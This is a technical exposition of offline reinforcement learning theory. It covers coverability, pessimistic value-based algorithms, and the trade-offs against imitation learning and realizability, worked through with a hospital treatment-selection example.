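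To prove this, first suppose some μ has an all-policy coefficient of C. Then no policy reaches any pair with a probability above C·μ(s, a). Since μ sums to one, the sum of each pair's highest probability under any policy is at most C. Now choose μ proportional to those highest probabilities. Each policy's probability of reaching a pair is at most the highest one, so its ratio to μ is at most the sum. The best data therefore contain each pair in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. The argument doesn't depend on time steps, so it also holds for the discounted occupancies in the earlier sections.

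In the hospital's problem, each of the 22 treatments has a policy that always prescribes it, so the highest probability any policy gives each treatment is 1, and these probabilities sum to 22. The best log for covering every policy spreads 1,000 patients evenly, with about 45 on each treatment. This log would be worse for most practical purposes, because the coefficient for always B rises from 10 to 22, the coefficient for always A rises from 1.25 to 22, and the share of logged patients cured falls from 68.5% to about 52%.

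Coverability never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, and it can be far smaller. If the hospital distinguishes 1,000 types of patient, there are 22,000 pairs, 22 for each type. But no policy controls which type of patient arrives, so a type that makes up a share p of arrivals contributes 22p to the sum. The shares add up to 1, so the total is 22. Coverability also can't exceed the number of policies in the class, because an equal mixture of their data covers each of them. A hospital choosing among five fixed protocols has a coverability of at most 5, however complicated the patients' histories are.

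Sometimes no policy can produce the best distribution. Suppose one patient in 100 develops a complication, every policy gives A to the other 99, and the policies differ only in which of the 22 treatments they give to complicated cases. The sum is 0.99 + 22 × 0.01 = 1.21. In the distribution that achieves this coefficient, 18% of cases are complicated, and the hospital can't make complications that common by changing its prescriptions. If it treats patients as they arrive, it does best by spreading the complicated cases evenly over the treatments, which gives a coefficient of 22. To get close to 1.21, it would have to seek out complicated cases elsewhere.

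### Trees and low-rank processes

The size of coverability depends mostly on whether different histories lead back to the same states. Chen and Jiang show how large it can get with a tree that has |A| actions at each of H steps, where every sequence of actions leads to its own state. The last step has |A|^H state-action pairs, and for each pair, some policy reaches it with probability 1. These probabilities sum to |A|^H, so no dataset has a smaller all-policy coefficient.

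If patients receive three treatments in a row and each sequence leaves them in a different condition, the hospital's coverability is 22³, or 10,648. The hospital would need 484,000 patients to have as many patients per sequence as the evenly spread log has per treatment. With five treatments in a row, coverability passes five million. These sequences form a tree, where only one history leads to each state, so covering states and actions is no easier than covering whole trajectories. A tree with two actions and 20 steps has a coverability of 1,048,576, compared with 2 for the one-state process from the first section, which has the same number of actions and steps.

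Chen and Jiang show that the tree's large coefficient reflects real difficulty, not just a loose bound. They let every leaf give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one leaf where the probability is 1/2 + ε. Each choice of the better leaf defines a different process, so there are |A|^H processes, and finding that leaf is as hard as finding the best of |A|^H unrelated treatments. Any learner needs on the order of |A|^H · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, even if it can explore freely. Chen and Jiang supply function classes that satisfy realizability and completeness, and whose log sizes grow only in proportion to H, so the function classes don't cause the difficulty. Better-chosen data wouldn't help either, because the lower bound also applies to learners that explore, and they can reproduce any data distribution when every process has the same known, deterministic transitions. Chen and Jiang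 conclude that the coverage assumption is about the environment as well as the data, and perhaps more about the environment.

At the other extreme are low-rank processes. A process has rank d if its transition probabilities factor into vectors of length d:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ ψ(s′).

Under a policy π, the next state then has the distribution E_π[φ]ᵀ ψ(s′). The policy affects only the d numbers in E_π[φ], so at each step the state distributions of all policies lie in a d-dimensional space, however many states there are. We can therefore pick d policies such that every other policy's state distribution is a linear combination of theirs with weights between −1 and 1. No policy's probability of reaching a state can then exceed the sum of the d policies' probabilities, which is d times their average. An equal mixture of the d policies therefore covers all states with a coefficient of at most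 d. If the last action is chosen uniformly at random, the mixture also covers all state-action pairs, with a coefficient of at most |A|·d. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the same factor of |A| between the state and state-action versions of coverability.

The d policies exist, but the learner still has to find them. To do so, it must estimate the state distributions at that step, which requires data that already cover the step. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) avoids this circularity by working forwards. Once the data cover step h − 1, the learner can estimate the distributions at step h, use those estimates to pick d policies, and collect new data with them. This brings the coefficient at step h back down to d, and the learner can move on to the next step.

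Problems with rich observations can also have low coverability. In a game, the player may see millions of different screen images although the game has only a few hundred underlying positions. Chen and Jiang show that if the images come from a finite set Z of hidden states, some mixture of policies has a coefficient of at most |Z|·|A|. With 50 hidden positions and 4 actions, that is 200 for any number of images. Xie and colleagues add that coverability doesn't rise when the state also records things that change over time regardless of what the learner does, such as the weather outside the hospital. A policy can base its treatments on the weather and so create a correlation between the weather and the patient's condition, but the result still holds because, for each condition, a single policy that ignores the weather is best at reaching it in all weathers.

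### Why the single-policy version is trivial

Defined in the same way, "single-policy coverability" would be the smallest coefficient that any data distribution achieves for the optimal policy. Xie and colleagues point out that this number is 1 in every environment, because the optimal policy's own data match its occupancy exactly. It is 1 for the hospital, where the data would come from a doctor who always prescribes B. It is also 1 for the tree, although a learner starting without data needs on the order of |A|^H attempts to find the good leaf. The number therefore doesn't measure how hard the optimal policy is to find. A log covers a good policy when the decisions it records happen to include the ones that policy would make.

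The refined coefficients from the first section, which compare distributions only on Bellman errors, have a similar weakness even when they apply to every policy. Xie and colleagues consider a binary tree in which only one action at one leaf gives a reward, and a class of functions that each put all their value on one state-action pair per step. Every wrong function in this class has a Bellman error of 1 somewhere along the optimal path. Data from that path alone would therefore be enough to rule out every wrong function, and the refined all-policy coefficient is at most H. But a learner that has to find the path by trial and error faces 2^H possible endings, or about a million for H = 20. Their example requires coverage only on average across steps, and they leave open whether the same result holds when the data must cover each step separately.

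### What low coverability gives an online learner

Ordinary coverability, with its maximum over all policies, is informative about exploration. Xie and colleagues prove a guarantee for an online learner, one that can try out policies and see what happens. It concerns an existing algorithm called GOLF, which repeats four steps:

1. Keep every function in F whose squared Bellman error on the data so far is small enough to be consistent with the truth.
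2. Among these, pick the function that predicts the highest return.
3. Run its greedy policy for one episode.
4. Add the new transitions to the data.

The guarantee assumes that F is finite and complete under the best-action update and that each run's total reward lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over T episodes is then at most

O( H · √( C_cov · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T ) ).

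The average shortfall per episode falls roughly as 1/√T, and the number of states doesn't appear.

The proof reuses the identity from the previous section. With high probability, Q* is always among the functions that remain, so the predicted return is at least the optimal one. If the policy earns less than predicted, the chosen function must have large Bellman errors along the policy's path. The function fits the past data, so these errors must be mostly at pairs that earlier episodes rarely visited. Xie and colleagues treat a pair as new until past policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to C_cov times its weight in the best possible data distribution. The total loss at new pairs is then at most 2C_cov for each step of the run. For the remaining pairs, there is enough past data, and coverage ensures that small errors on the data mean small errors under the policy. The learner never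 needs to know or search for the best distribution.

In the tree, the guarantee gives no useful bound until T exceeds |A|^H, as it should be. Elsewhere, its main weakness is that it assumes completeness, which is no easier to justify online than offline. Xie and colleagues (2022) left open whether low coverability and realizability alone would be enough.

### Collecting broad data on purpose

A policy's occupancy doesn't depend on rewards, so data that cover every policy can be used for goals nobody had in mind when collecting them. Xie and colleagues also give algorithms for such reward-free exploration. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with neural networks on simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a robot arm. In their framework, ExORL, they collect transitions without any reward, label them with the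 reward for a chosen task, then train an offline learner on the result.

The study compared nine ways of collecting data. One acted uniformly at random, and the others sought out transitions that a model predicted badly, states unlike earlier ones, or a varied set of skills. Each method normally ran for a million interactions with the environment. Five learning algorithms then trained on each dataset, with ten random seeds. One was behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions. Three were offline algorithms, TD3+BC, CRR and CQL, which discourage actions that the data don't support. The fifth was TD3, a standard online algorithm that doesn't discourage such actions.

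TD3 usually did best on the exploratory data. On the walker, it performed 106% better on average over four tasks when it learned from reward-free data than from the training history of an agent rewarded for standing. Among datasets of a million transitions, one that was 25% exploratory did nearly as well as a fully exploratory one on tasks other than the one the rest of its data came from. TD3+BC did best on purely task-specific data. These results fit the theory of the previous section, since TD3 acts on plain estimates and needs data on any action those estimates might lead it to choose. But the experiments didn't measure any coverage coefficient, and Yarats and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

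More exploration was not always better. For the robot arm, purely random data beat the data from every deliberate exploration method, because those methods drove the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. No dataset led to near-optimal performance on a running task for a simulated cheetah.

Acting at random is also a poor way to reach states that require a long sequence of correct actions. Suppose a run lasts up to 20 steps, and at each step one of two actions continues it while the other ends it. Each step has at most three cases to cover (the two actions and having already stopped), so coverability is at most 3. But a random log reaches the 20th decision in only one of every 2^19 runs on average, so its coefficient there for the policy that always continues is 2^20, over a million. Low coverability therefore doesn't guarantee that acting at random will produce data with broad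 coverage.

In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schweighofer and colleagues measured a dataset's state-action coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs it contains, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. They also measured trajectory quality, the normalized average return of the logged runs. In 6,750 training trials across six small simulated environments, variants of DQN, which do not constrain the learned policy, needed high state-action coverage to do well. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the data did well when either measure was high, and behaviour cloning was competitive with the best of them when trajectory quality was high.

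Counting distinct pairs is much cruder than C_π. The hospital's log contains all 22 treatments, so it gets the same count as the evenly spread log, even though its all-policy coefficient is 200 and the even log's is 22. Schweighofer and colleagues start from the entropy of the occupancy, which would distinguish the two logs, and then simplify it to a count. Measured by entropy, the hospital's log is about as varied as an even split among 2.6 treatments.

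Later experiments mostly support the claim that breadth matters. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) applied the same two measures to games with very large numbers of players. State-action coverage correlated strongly with performance, and trajectory quality was a weaker predictor except for expert or fully random data.

In earlier benchmarks, random data was generally the worst source and slightly noisy expert data the best. But van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained an offline learner to schedule jobs on machines and found that random schedules could be the best training data, ahead of schedules from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. They attribute this to two features of scheduling: every action immediately earns a reward that reflects the true objective, and every schedule takes the same number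 of steps, whether an expert or a random rule produced it. A random rule therefore always reaches the end, unlike in the 20-step example. They see no reason to expect the same ordering in robotics and Atari games, where random behaviour often fails early.

Their learner includes CQL's penalty on the estimated values of actions outside the data, so broad data can help cautious methods too. The benefit may disappear when the logged behaviour is already good. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) compared DQN with CQL on datasets rich in rewards, with and without a step that enforced broad coverage. Broad coverage improved DQN substantially in every environment. CQL showed no substantial gain, because its pessimism already allowed it to learn reliably from good trajectories that covered little else.

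## How can data that cover a single good policy be enough?

A pessimistic learner chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound, so it doesn't need data on every action that might look good by chance. How much worse it can do than a given policy therefore depends mainly on how well the data cover that policy.

### One decision

Suppose the learner has a lower bound L(π) on the return of every policy in its class, and that all the bounds are valid, so L(π) ≤ J(π). It outputs the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound. For any comparator π_cp in the class,

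J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π_cp).

The first inequality holds because the bounds are valid, and the second because of how the learner chose π̂. Subtracting from J(π_cp) gives

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_cp) − L(π_cp).

The right-hand side is the gap between the comparator's true return and its lower bound, which measures our uncertainty about the comparator. It doesn't depend on how well the data cover π̂. If the data cover a policy poorly, its lower bound is low and the learner usually won't choose it. If the learner does choose it, its true return is still at least as high as the comparator's lower bound.

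Usually L(π) is an estimate minus a penalty b(π). If every estimate is within its penalty of the true return, the comparator's true return exceeds its lower bound L(π_cp) by at most 2b(π_cp), so the loss is at most that much too.

For one-decision problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues take the penalty from Hoeffding's inequality:

b(a) = √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of patients who received treatment a and |A| is the number of treatments. With 22 treatments and δ = 0.10, the chance that any treatment's true rate lies below its lower bound is at most 0.05, and so is the chance that any lies above the corresponding upper bound. The table takes the observed rates of A and B to equal their true rates and gives the rare treatment the luckiest possible record.

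| Treatment | Patients | Observed rate | Penalty | Lower bound | Largest loss against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.70 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.123 |
| B | 100 | 0.75 | 0.174 | 0.576 | 0.349 |
| Rare, 5 successes in 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.780 | 0.220 | no useful limit |

The pessimistic learner picks A, which is 0.05 worse than B, well within the guaranteed limit of 0.349. The two guarantees in the last column depend on both tails, so they hold together with 90% confidence. The lower bounds depend on only one tail, so the hospital can also be 95% confident that A cures at least 63.8% of patients.

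A rare treatment that cured all five of its patients would still rank far below A. The learner would choose it only if A's observed rate fell below 0.282, which is practically impossible over 800 patients with a true rate of 0.70. Across repeated logs of this kind, the learner picks B less than one time in ten and A otherwise, so it cures slightly more than 70% of patients on average, compared with 68.5% for the doctors and about 52% for the learner that picked the highest observed rate.

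However, the learner is slow to adopt a better treatment when the log has less data on it. If the log grows in the same proportions and the observed rates stay at their true values, the learner switches from A to B once the log reaches about 5,100 patients.

Since N(a) is n divided by the treatment's coverage coefficient, the maximum loss guaranteed against a policy that always gives one treatment is √(2 C_π ln(2|A|/δ)/n). The other treatments affect this bound only through the logarithm of their number. Adding 1,000 treatments that no patient has received makes the all-policy coefficient infinite. But Rashidinejad and colleagues give an untried treatment an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so the learner never prefers it to A. The bound rises only from 0.123 to 0.158 against A, and from 0.349 to 0.446 against B.

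### A penalty at every step

With several decisions in a row, the learner has to be pessimistic about where an action leads as well as about its immediate reward. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, do this with pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. Runs last H steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm works backwards from the last step:

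1. Set the value after the last step to zero.
2. At step h, use the log to estimate, for each state-action pair, the reward plus the value already computed for the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a) at least as large as the error of that estimate.
4. Cut the result off at zero from below and at the largest possible remaining reward from above.
5. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, record that result as the state's value, and move back one step.

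The penalties must be valid for all pairs and steps at once, with high probability. When they are,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_{π*}[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ],

where π* is the optimal policy. This is the one-decision bound added up along the optimal policy's path.

As with fitted Q-iteration, the proof splits the loss into underestimates along the path of π* and overestimates along the path of π̂. Subtracting the penalty makes each value at most the true reward plus the value assigned to the next state, which removes the overestimates. An underestimate can reach 2Γ_h, with one Γ_h from the estimation error and one from the penalty. Jin and colleagues call the overestimation term "spurious correlation", because the chosen policy and the errors in its estimates come from the same data. They call the underestimation term "intrinsic uncertainty".

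A penalty at a later step also lowers the estimated value of the earlier choices that lead to it. Suppose 100 patients started on drug X, which leads to condition u. Four of them then received one follow-up and all recovered, while the other 96 received a different follow-up and did badly. Another 400 patients started on drug Y, which leads to condition v. They all received the same standard follow-up, and 280 recovered. Let the penalty be 1/√N at both steps. After the penalty, the best follow-up in u is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the one in v is worth 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. One step earlier, X is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and Y is worth 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6. A learner without penalties would start with X because of the four recoveries, but the pessimistic learner starts with Y. If the penalties are valid, the pessimistic learner's policy is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2 worse than the Y route.

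PEVI doesn't need independent transitions. Jin and colleagues require only that each reward and next state depend on the past through the current state and action alone. The people collecting the data may choose actions adaptively, even by running an online learning algorithm, so the log could come from doctors who changed how they chose treatments as results came in.

For large problems, Jin and colleagues work with linear decision processes, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector φ(s, a). The penalty is then

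Γ_h(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged pairs at step h, plus a small stabilizing term, and β is a scale factor. If each pair has its own feature, this is β divided by roughly the square root of the pair's count. In the earlier dose example, the penalty for dose 4 is about 3.2 times the penalty for dose 1, although no patient received either.

With d features and K logged runs that cover the optimal policy's features, PEVI's loss is at most of order d^(3/2) H²/√K, up to logarithms. There is also a lower bound: for any algorithm, some linear process and dataset make the expected loss at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) along the optimal path. Therefore, no algorithm can improve on PEVI in the worst case by more than the factor β, which is of order dH. Using a separate part of the log for each step reduces this factor to order √d·H.

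### The worst value function that fits the data

PEVI needs a valid error bound at every state-action pair. Such a bound can be derived with linear features, but perhaps not for a general function class. Penalizing pairs one at a time can also produce needlessly low bounds on value, because it sets every estimate to its worst value at once, even though that combination may be inconsistent with the data.

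Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that predates the work on coverability, bound the return of a whole policy instead. For each policy π in the class Π, their algorithm does the following:

1. For every f in F, estimate the squared Bellman error of f on the data, using the second fitted function that removes the variance of the next state.
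2. Keep every f whose estimated error is at most a threshold ε.
3. Among these, find the function that gives π the lowest return from the starting state, and use that return as the policy's lower bound.

The algorithm outputs the policy with the highest lower bound on its return. The true value function Q^π passes the test in step 2 with high probability, and when it does, the lowest return estimated by any remaining function can't exceed the true return of π.

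The hospital's log shows the difference between the two kinds of bound. With one decision and no restriction on F beyond success rates between 0 and 1, the error in step 1 is the average over patients of the squared difference between the proposed and observed rates. Suppose ε is 0.01, which is large enough to keep the true rates in well over 95% of logs, and all observed rates again equal the true ones. The lowest consistent value is 0.588 for always giving A, 0.434 for always giving B, and 0.585 for treating patients with the same mix as the doctors. The value for the mix can't be lower because lowering every rate by 0.1 already reaches the permitted error. Lowering each treatment's rate as far as it could go on its own, and then averaging, would give a bound of 0.514 for the mix, but no single list of rates within the threshold gives it a value that low.

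The main theorem resembles the all-policy guarantee, with one change. If F contains the value function of every policy in Π and satisfies Bellman completeness for every policy in Π, then for any comparator in Π, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( C_{π_cp} · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

The comparator's coefficient replaces the maximum over all policies. Everything else is the same, including the rate in n and the dependence on the horizon. Xie and colleagues state the result with C_π^sq, which compares only Bellman errors and is never larger than C_π.

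To prove this, let f_min be the function that sets the comparator's lower bound. The one-decision argument gives J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_cp) − J_{f_min}(π_cp). The right-hand side equals the average of T^π f_min − f_min under the comparator's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, by the identity for estimated returns. Because f_min passed the test, its Bellman error is small on the data, and coverage of the comparator keeps it small under the comparator's occupancy. The learner's function for its own policy π̂ may still be badly wrong, but only by being too low.

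"Single-policy" refers only to the data condition. Realizability and completeness still have to hold for every policy in Π. The next section is about how far those two conditions can be weakened.

The data also don't have to cover a comparator completely. The full theorem splits the comparator's occupancy into a part that the data cover up to some coefficient and a remainder. The remainder adds to the bound in proportion to its size and to how much the surviving functions disagree there. For example, a policy that gives B to 99% of patients and an untried drug to the other 1% has an infinite C_π, yet the untried drug can add at most 0.01 to the loss. The split exists only in the proof, so the user doesn't have to choose it, and the guarantee holds for the best split. Xie and colleagues point out that many earlier methods instead require the user to set an explicit cut-off on density ratios.

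If a single policy in Π produced the log, that policy is a covered comparator. Its coefficient is 1, so the learned policy falls short of it by at most the estimation error for C = 1.

Going through all policies in Π one by one is hopeless in large problems. Xie and colleagues therefore give a practical variant, pessimistic soft policy iteration, or PSPI:

1. Start with the policy π₁ that picks actions uniformly at random.
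2. In round t, find the function f_t in F that minimizes f(s₀, π_t) + λ · (estimated Bellman error of f for π_t), where s₀ is the starting state.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η f_t(s, a)) and rescale, which gives π_{t+1}.
4. After T rounds, output a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

PSPI uses the weight λ instead of the threshold ε, and gradually shifts towards actions that look better instead of searching over policies. With linear functions, step 2 only requires minimizing a quadratic. The guarantee is weaker, because the bound on its loss shrinks as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the exhaustive version. More rounds improve the optimization but enlarge the set of policies the algorithm might produce, and about n^(2/5) rounds balances the two best.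 For linear functions, the rate improves to n^(−1/3). The paper contains no experiments with PSPI.

### Must the data cover the optimal policy?

Authors often present coverage of the optimal policy as the minimum that offline learning requires. The inequality for one decision doesn't need it. It holds for every comparator at once, so

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ J(π) − 2b(π) ].

In the hospital example, comparison with A guarantees a success rate of at least 0.70 − 0.123 = 0.577, while comparison with the optimal treatment, B, guarantees only 0.75 − 0.349 = 0.401. A gives the stronger guarantee, even though it is the worse treatment, because the data on it are much better. If no patient had received B, the coefficient of the optimal policy would be infinite, but the guarantee of 0.577 would still hold. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for any covered action, and Xie and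 colleagues prove it for any covered policy in the class.

A more ambitious guarantee, that the learned policy will be close to the best one in any environment, requires data that cover the optimal policy, or something that replaces that coverage. Suppose A cures 70% of patients, nobody received B, and B might cure either 95% or 5%. The data look the same in both cases. Compared with the best policy, a learner that prescribes B with probability p has a cure rate that is lower by 0.25(1 − p) in the first case and by 0.65p in the second. Whatever p is, the shortfall is at least 0.18 in one of the two cases, however many patients received A. Jiang and Xie call coverage of the optimal policy unavoidable, which is correct for this guarantee.

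Other information, such as the straight line in the dose example, can still substitute for the coverage that C_π measures. The learner can also do nearly as well as the best policy without data on it, if a covered policy is nearly optimal. For instance, A's cure rate is only five percentage points lower than B's. But the learner can't tell how small that difference is from a log that doesn't contain B.

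### From imitation to offline learning

If the log comes from an expert, a learner can just copy the expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues study how the achievable loss changes as the log becomes less like an expert's, as measured by the optimal policy's coefficient, C*. The table omits constants and logarithms; N is the number of samples and S is the number of states, or types of patient.

| Problem | Loss of the lower-bound rule | Smallest loss any learner can guarantee |
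|---|---|---|
| One state, one decision, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One state, one decision, 1 < C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Several states, one decision | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Sequential decisions, general C* | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

The third row shows the transition most clearly. With a pure expert log, C* is 1 and the loss is of order S/N, the rate that imitation achieves. This loss comes from patient types whose right treatment never appears in the log. As other people's decisions enter the log, C* rises and the square-root term becomes the larger one. For 50 patient types and 10,000 records, the expression is 0.005 at C* = 1, about 0.027 at C* = 1.1 and about 0.22 at C* = 10. The same algorithm achieves the best possible rate over the whole range without needing C* as an input.

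With only one state, the lower-bound rule is not optimal for every value of C*. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the log's distribution, so the learner can ignore outcomes and pick the most common action. If the best treatment has an 80% share, the expected loss from doing this is at most about 0.01 with 20 patients and shrinks exponentially as patients are added. Picking the most common action fails completely once C* exceeds 2. A very large penalty turns the lower-bound rule into the most-common-action rule, and a very small one turns it into the rule that picks the action with the best estimate. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no fixed confidence level is optimal on both sides of 2.

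Copying the most common action loses its advantage when there is more than one type of patient. Suppose one patient in ten has a complication, but these patients make up 18% of the log. Slightly more than half of them received the wrong treatment, while everyone else received the right one. C* is only about 1.1, yet copying the most common action gives every patient with a complication the wrong treatment, however long the log is. The lower-bound rule uses outcomes, so it eventually chooses the right treatment for them as the log grows.

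For sequential decisions, the upper and lower bounds in the table do not match. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm, VI-LCB, subtracts Hoeffding penalties during value iteration. It may need 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as necessary, which is 100 times as much at γ = 0.9. They also prove a faster rate of S/((1 − γ)⁴N) when C* is within about 1/N of 1. For values of C* between that range and clearly larger ones, their upper bound depends on C*, while the lower bound depends on C* − 1. They conjecture that the algorithm is optimal there too and that their analysis is too loose.

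They expected a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, combined with a variance-reduction technique, to remove the extra factor in the horizon. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same penalty to any two actions with equal counts, while Bernstein's gives a smaller penalty to an action whose outcomes vary less. A treatment that succeeds 98% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for one that succeeds half the time, so its success rate is less uncertain for the same number of patients. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) first analyses a plain PEVI for finite problems of H steps, with a penalty of order H/√N. The resulting loss from n runs is of order √(H⁴SC*/n), which improves on VI-LCB by a factor of H. The paper then analyses a Bernstein version. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*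 (2022) studies how much data is needed by model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities and plan with the estimates.

Hard examples from Zurek and colleagues show that covering the comparator's long-run behaviour isn't enough when the objective is average reward per step. A hospital might have excellent records of patients on maintenance treatment but no records of how they were stabilized. The data match the long-run routine perfectly, so a coverage coefficient computed from the stationary distribution is 1. But the data don't show how to get a newly admitted patient to maintenance treatment, and a learned policy that never does so loses reward at every later step.

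### When imitation does as well

On the hospital's log, an imitator that copies the doctors' most common treatment chooses A, as the pessimistic learner usually does. The pessimistic learner therefore gains almost nothing from the 1,000 recorded outcomes. The outcomes would matter if A were a poor treatment that cured, say, only 40% of patients. The lower bound on its cure rate would then be about 34%, so the pessimistic learner would choose B while the imitator still chose A. Outcomes also matter in longer logs, because they eventually lead the pessimistic learner to switch to B, which the imitator never does.

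Imitation does as well as the lower-bound rule when almost all of the log comes from somebody who already acts well and most of the remaining errors come from cases the log doesn't contain. In the theory, this corresponds to C* near 1, where the two methods have the same worst-case rate.

Offline learning can still do better than imitation in some environments, even on an expert's data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) identify properties of such environments in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They also show that offline learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can outperform imitation of expert data, especially when runs are long. This is probably because noisy logs contain mistakes and their consequences, which an expert's log may lack. In their experiments on robotic manipulation, mazes and Atari games, offline methods did significantly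 better than imitation when rewards were sparse or the data came from noisy sources.

Those comparisons date from 2022 and used the methods of that time. In 2025, van Remmerden and colleagues' offline learner learned successfully from random schedules. This fits the comparisons in one respect, since imitating random schedules can only produce more random schedules. But rewards in that problem aren't sparse, so the result doesn't test the claim about sparse rewards.

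### Where deep-learning versions depart from the theory

The guarantees depend on valid lower bounds. Deep-learning methods keep the general idea by lowering the values of actions outside the data or by keeping the learned policy close to the logged one, but there is usually no proof that the resulting values are lower bounds at a known confidence level. Xie and colleagues noted in 2021 that the arguments for CQL and an earlier method, BCQ, were sound for problems with small numbers of states, but that the extension to general function classes was heuristic. Another method, which learns a model of the environment, had a partial theory, but the theory assumed a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, which is very hard to obtain for a neural network.

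Imperfect optimization can also break the guarantee. The lower bound of Xie and colleagues is the minimum estimate of the policy's return over all functions that fit the data. If gradient descent stops above that minimum, the computed value can exceed the policy's true return, and the first inequality in the proof fails. PSPI's guarantee assumes a procedure that solves this minimization, which is easy for linear functions and uncertain for neural networks.

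The penalties in the proofs are also far too large to use as written. For problems with several types of patient, the penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues contains a factor of 2,000 inside the square root. With two types of patient, 22 treatments and δ = 0.10, a treatment's penalty for one type would fall below 1, the whole range of success rates, only after about 13,600 patients of that type had received it. The threshold of Xie and colleagues contains a factor of 139. If the hospital considered every list of 22 success rates in whole percentages, the threshold on its 1,000 records would be about 15. No list can have a squared error above 1, so every list would pass and every treatment would have a lower bound of zero.

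Practitioners therefore tune the strength of the pessimism. Tuning it well requires knowing how the candidate policies would perform, and Xie and colleagues point out that estimating this from logged data alone can be unreliable. The best method may also depend on the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite reports from 2020 in which methods that keep the policy close to the logged one did better on nearly expert data, while methods that learn a model did better on randomly collected data. The theory offers one rule that adapts to both kinds of data, but the proof that it is optimal across the whole range between them covers only problems with a single decision.

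## What else must be assumed when coverage is weak?

Coverage alone is never sufficient. The all-policy guarantee also needed Bellman completeness, and the single-policy guarantee needed it for every policy in the class. Realizability would be easier to accept, but Chen and Jiang conjectured that it can't replace completeness, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

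Other papers looked for a substitute for completeness. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) strengthened the coverage condition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) and *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) examined whether it helps if the log contains whole trajectories instead of separate transitions. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) studied logs that cover only the optimal policy.

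In the table, "learnable" means that the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of states and grows at most polynomially with the coverage coefficient, the horizon, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of functions in F (or the number of features, if F is linear). The task is to find a good policy unless the table mentions evaluation.

| Policies covered | What the function class must satisfy | Form of the data | Result | Source |
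|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Completeness | Transitions | Learnable | Chen and Jiang |
| All, plus every possible next state | Contains Q* | Transitions | Learnable | Xie and Jiang |
| All | Contains every policy's value function | Transitions | Not learnable | Foster and colleagues |
| All | Linear, contains every policy's value function | Trajectories from one logging policy | Learnable | Tkachuk and colleagues |
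| All | Contains the evaluated policy's value function | Trajectories | Evaluation not learnable | Jia and colleagues |
| All | Contains a value function, without further structure | Trajectories | Left open in 2024 | Jia and colleagues |
| One | Contains every policy's value function; complete for every policy | Transitions | Learnable | Xie, Cheng and colleagues |
| One | Contains one value function; a second class contains one density ratio | Transitions | Learnable | Zhan and colleagues |
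| One | Contains Q*; complete | Transitions or trajectories | Not learnable | Liu and colleagues |
| One | Contains Q*; complete; the best action is clearly better than the others in every state | Transitions | Learnable | Liu and colleagues |

### Why realizability is not enough even with full coverage

Foster and colleagues' example can be retold as a medical problem. A doctor chooses between two procedures. Procedure 1 has a known value of 0.375. Procedure 2 leaves the patient in one of a huge number of intermediate conditions, and the patient then moves to a permanent outcome without any further decisions. Outcome X has a reward of 1 and outcome Y has a reward of 0. The log also includes intermediate conditions that no treatment leads to, and patients in those conditions move to Y or to a third outcome, Z.

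The doctor may be in either of two worlds. The values leave out discounting.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate conditions that procedure 2 can lead to | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of moving from one of these to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
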